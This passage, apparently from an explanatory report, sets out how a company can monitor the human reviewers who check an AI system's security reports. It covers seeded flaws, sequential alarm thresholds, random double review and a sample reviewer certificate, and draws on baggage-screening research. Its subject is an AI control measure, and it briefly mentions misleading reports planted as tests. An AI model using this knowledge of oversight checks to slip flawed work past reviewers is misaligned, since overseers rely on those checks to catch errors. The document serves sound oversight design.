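Most ordinary claims reveal little about the reviewer because so few are false. The company can learn far more from a *seeded case*, one with a known answer that it slips into her work unannounced. Here each seeded case is a single check with a plain flaw, one she will always find if she carries out the check correctly. Out of 20 such cases, she misses an average of about 0.4 if her c is 0.979 and about 8 if it has fallen to 0.6. A month of seeded cases therefore reveals a drop that would not show up in half a year of ordinary records.

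The procedure might work like this:

1. Engineers who don't work with the reviewer write the cases, covering every class of flaw on the company's list, and use each case only once.
2. The review software inserts one case a day at a random time, in the same format as the AI system's real answers.
3. Once she has given her verdict, the software tells her that the flaw was planted, shows her where it was, and replaces the case with a real check.
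4. The software records her verdict separately, so that a seeded case can neither end a real review nor count as one of its five passes.

A few seeded cases should have no flaw, to reveal whether she has started rejecting too much.

Airports have for years used a similar system called *threat image projection*, which inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was artificial. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

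The results are misleading if people can recognise the artificial cases. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that some projected images look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or implausible combinations. A screener could learn to spot the artefacts instead of the weapons. The software company can test for this by mixing old seeded cases with real failed checks and asking other reviewers to tell them apart. If the reviewers do better than chance, the seeded cases need to be more realistic.

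Seeded cases also change how people handle the real ones. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the real trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with known answers and feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the real trials, with no significant increase in false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the students improved because targets seemed more common. They also suggested that the benefit was largest for the kind of target that appeared most often in the added trials, which is another reason to seed every class of flaw.

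The mix of seeded cases also affects which errors people make. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people labeled blood cells on a commercial platform, where a third of the images were seeded cases with known answers. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the other images. When they also made up 20% of the seeded images, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the rest. When they made up half of the seeded images, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

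These results are compatible with those of Caruso and colleagues, who found that feedback after every trial makes the effect of rarity worse. Such feedback keeps showing people how rare the targets are, whereas feedback on seeded cases alone makes them seem common.

For the software reviewer, 20 seeded flaws a month would far outnumber the three or so false claims in her ordinary work. They would probably make her more alert, so her results would apply only while the seeding continued. If the company planted flaws for only one month a year, it would probably overestimate how carefully she works in the other eleven. Her certificate should therefore list the rate of seeding among her working conditions.

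### Raising an alarm early

The company can update an evidence value after every seeded case, as in the protocol's own guarantee, except that this value measures the evidence against the reviewer. If it instead waited until the end of the month to count her misses, a reviewer who had declined badly would keep approving reports until then.

The value starts at 1, and the alarm goes off if it reaches 50. The company compares the miss rate the standard permits, 2.1%, with one it would consider alarming, say 20%. Each miss multiplies the value by 0.20/0.021, or about 9.5, and each catch multiplies it by 0.80/0.979, or about 0.82. By the same betting argument as before, if a reviewer meets the standard, the value has at most a one-in-fifty chance of ever reaching 50, however often the company checks it.

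With 20 cases a month, this means an alarm goes off if she misses two of the first four cases, three of the first 17, or four of all 20.

| Share of plain flaws she misses | Chance of an alarm within the month |
|---|---|
| 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 40% | 99% |

A reviewer whose c has fallen to 0.6 sets off the alarm within the first four cases more than half the time. Smaller declines take longer to detect. If she misses 10% of plain flaws, there is an 83% chance of an alarm within six months, but the first two or three months could easily pass without one.

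The company restarts the value each month because a long run of catches would otherwise push it so low that it would take many misses to reveal a later decline in the reviewer's performance. A *CUSUM chart*, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, instead resets the value to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This detects sudden declines sooner, but even a competent reviewer will eventually set off a false alarm.

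An alarm doesn't prove that she is incompetent. The company should stop giving her reports, check that the seeded cases were sound, and then test her again on new ones. It also needs to find out what went wrong, for instance whether most of her misses came late in the afternoon or all involved one class of flaw.

### Reviewing a random sample twice

Seeded cases contain only flaws that somebody thought of. To find other flaws, the company can have a second certified reviewer repeat a random sample of completed reviews. The second reviewer should have different training from the first and not know the first reviewer's verdicts.

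Rechecking a random sample of approvals is a poor way to detect a reviewer's decline when flaws are rare. After the decline, about 3.4 of her 983 approvals are wrong. A random 100 of them would include at least one wrong approval only about 30% of the time, and the second reviewer might miss it too. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.2% of her approvals are wrong, he would have to recheck about 1,500 without finding a flaw. But any flaw he does find is a real mistake, possibly of a kind that none of the company's tests included, and engineers can then write seeded cases of that kind.

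A company that has someone recheck a sample of reviews can make better use of that person's time by adding reviews that look careless. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who spend less time on reviews but approve just as much, who spend no longer on complicated cases, or who stop asking for information when the stakes are high. They also warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever the company measures. For example, a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave a report open without reading it. The company should therefore keep part of the sample random and use these signs only to choose the rest.

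Two reviewers can also work on every report, as some breast-screening programmes require, but the evidence that this helps with rare targets is mixed. In one experiment in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, having two people search together didn't help them find more rare targets. Other researchers did find a benefit, according to Becker and colleagues. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases didn't improve detection over double screening. A company that can afford both has good reason to use both, since test cases measure one reviewer's decline and a second reviewer may catch her mistakes before a program goes out.

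### The completed certificate

For the software reviewer, the certificate might look like this. The dates and results are invented.

| | |
|---|---|
| **Holder** | Reviewer A.N. |
| **Task** | Checking the current AI system's security reports on payment software against the company's fixed list of requirements |
| **Aids** | The company's code-search tool only |
| **Working conditions** | At most eight reports a day, AI answers within the permitted length, one seeded flaw a day |
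| **Error bound** | At most 2.1% of checks wrong, both for checks that should pass and for checks that should fail, with 95% confidence for each |
| **Evidence** | No mistakes on 143 checks of each kind under the worst permitted conditions; approved none of 59 wrong reports written to mislead her; rejected none of 29 right reports in the same style |
| **Guarantee it supports** | With five passes required, she accepts at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones |
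| **Valid** | 7 December 2026 to 6 December 2027 |
| **Suspended if** | The monthly monitoring raises an alarm; the AI system, the filter or the search tool changes; she exceeds the daily limit; the seeding stops; or she does no reviews for a month |
| **Void if** | She had seen the test answers or used an aid that the company hadn't permitted |

The guarantee alone would allow her to miss up to 9.9% of the checks that should fail. The company holds her to 2.1% on these checks too, so it can compare her misses on seeded flaws with a single standard. The guarantee also assumes that a correct check exposes at least half of the false claims. If engineers find that it exposes fewer, they have to recalculate the number of passes, even if her work is perfect.

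Because skill may not last, the overseer must retake the tests with new cases to renew her certificate. Similarly, international rules require airport screeners to train at regular intervals as well as at the start, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*.

When a reviewer's certificate lapses, the guarantee immediately stops covering her new approvals. Another certified reviewer has to take over her reports, or the company has to hold the programs back. What happens to her earlier approvals depends on why the certificate lapsed.

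If the certificate has expired or the company has replaced the AI system, the overseer's earlier approvals stand, because she met the conditions when she made them and nothing suggests that she had fallen below the standard.

After an alarm, the company can't be sure when her decline began. Another certified reviewer should re-review every program she has approved since the last month without an alarm, starting with those that would do the most damage if they were flawed. He should also recheck a sample from earlier months, because a reviewer who misses one plain flaw in ten has about a three in four chance of getting through a typical month without an alarm. A month's approvals come to about 157 reports, or 20 days' work. Even if her c was 0.6, they would contain only about half a flawed program on average, so finding none doesn't show that the alarm was false.

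If the certificate was void from the start, the company has no valid evidence about any of her approvals and has to repeat them all. Until then, it should tell customers which of their installed programs the guarantee no longer covers.
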